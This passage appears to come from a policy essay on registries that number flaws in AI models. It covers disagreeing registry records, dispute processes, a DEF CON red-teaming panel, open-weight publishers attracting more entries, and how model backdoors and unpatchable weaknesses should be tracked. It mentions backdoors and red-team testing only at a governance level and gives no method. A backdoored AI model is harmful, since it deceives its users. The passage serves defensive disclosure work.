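Separate registries become a problem when their records disagree. For example, one might list only version 2.1 of a model while another lists every derivative, or one might close its entry when the developer withdraws the release while another keeps it open until the weights are repaired. Two companies with the same file would then get different results if their scanners used different registries. Shared artifact identifiers would let them see that the records concerned the same weights, but not which record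 was right.

### Who answers for an entry

If a CNA wrongly accuses the agent model's developer, the developer can use the CVE Program's dispute process, and a Root can intervene. Fazelnia and colleagues would let companies, researchers and bug bounty providers assign AI-CVE IDs, but do not say who would authorise these assigners and correct their mistakes. AVID and Protect AI each control their own database.

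An event at the hacking conference DEF CON 32, described by Longpre and colleagues, is a small precedent for settling disputes over AI flaws. Participants received documents specifying each model's intended use and scope, and they had to submit statistically valid reports. An independent panel settled disagreements. A permanent registry could use a similar panel, though handling claims about millions of public models would be much harder than handling one event's reports.

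### Whether publishers would stop releasing models

None of these proposals measures whether numbering flaws would deter researchers from publishing models, as Spring and colleagues feared.

If each test produced a number, the most open publishers would probably collect the most entries, even if their models were no less secure than others. AVID's fifty entries for one Kimi model show how this could happen. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run hundreds of tests on it, while a company that keeps its model private avoids this scrutiny. A registry could reduce this unfairness by grouping related tests into one entry and publishing results from the same tests on comparable models.

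The concern is weaker for a backdoor. An honest publisher would want to know that someone had tampered with its model, and the number would help it reach users who had already downloaded it. Users would be glad to see a publisher deterred if it had planted the backdoor itself.

### Entries that cannot be closed

Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that many AI vulnerabilities can be only partly patched and can persist across model versions. They recommend treating some of these vulnerabilities as structural risks, which companies manage with safeguards and monitoring. A registry that numbered these weaknesses separately for each model could give every model as many as 31 entries, many of them impossible to close. Numbering each general weakness once, as CWE does, would avoid most of these entries.

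Specific flaws can also stay open for a long time. Fazelnia and colleagues give their example record the status "Resolved with defensive techniques", which treats a mitigation as a resolution. That would let a company close the entry, but it could hide the fact that the model remains vulnerable wherever nobody has applied the defences.

The sample record avoids this by listing the user's remedy separately from the developer's fix, so a company could close its own finding while version 2.1 remained unfixed.
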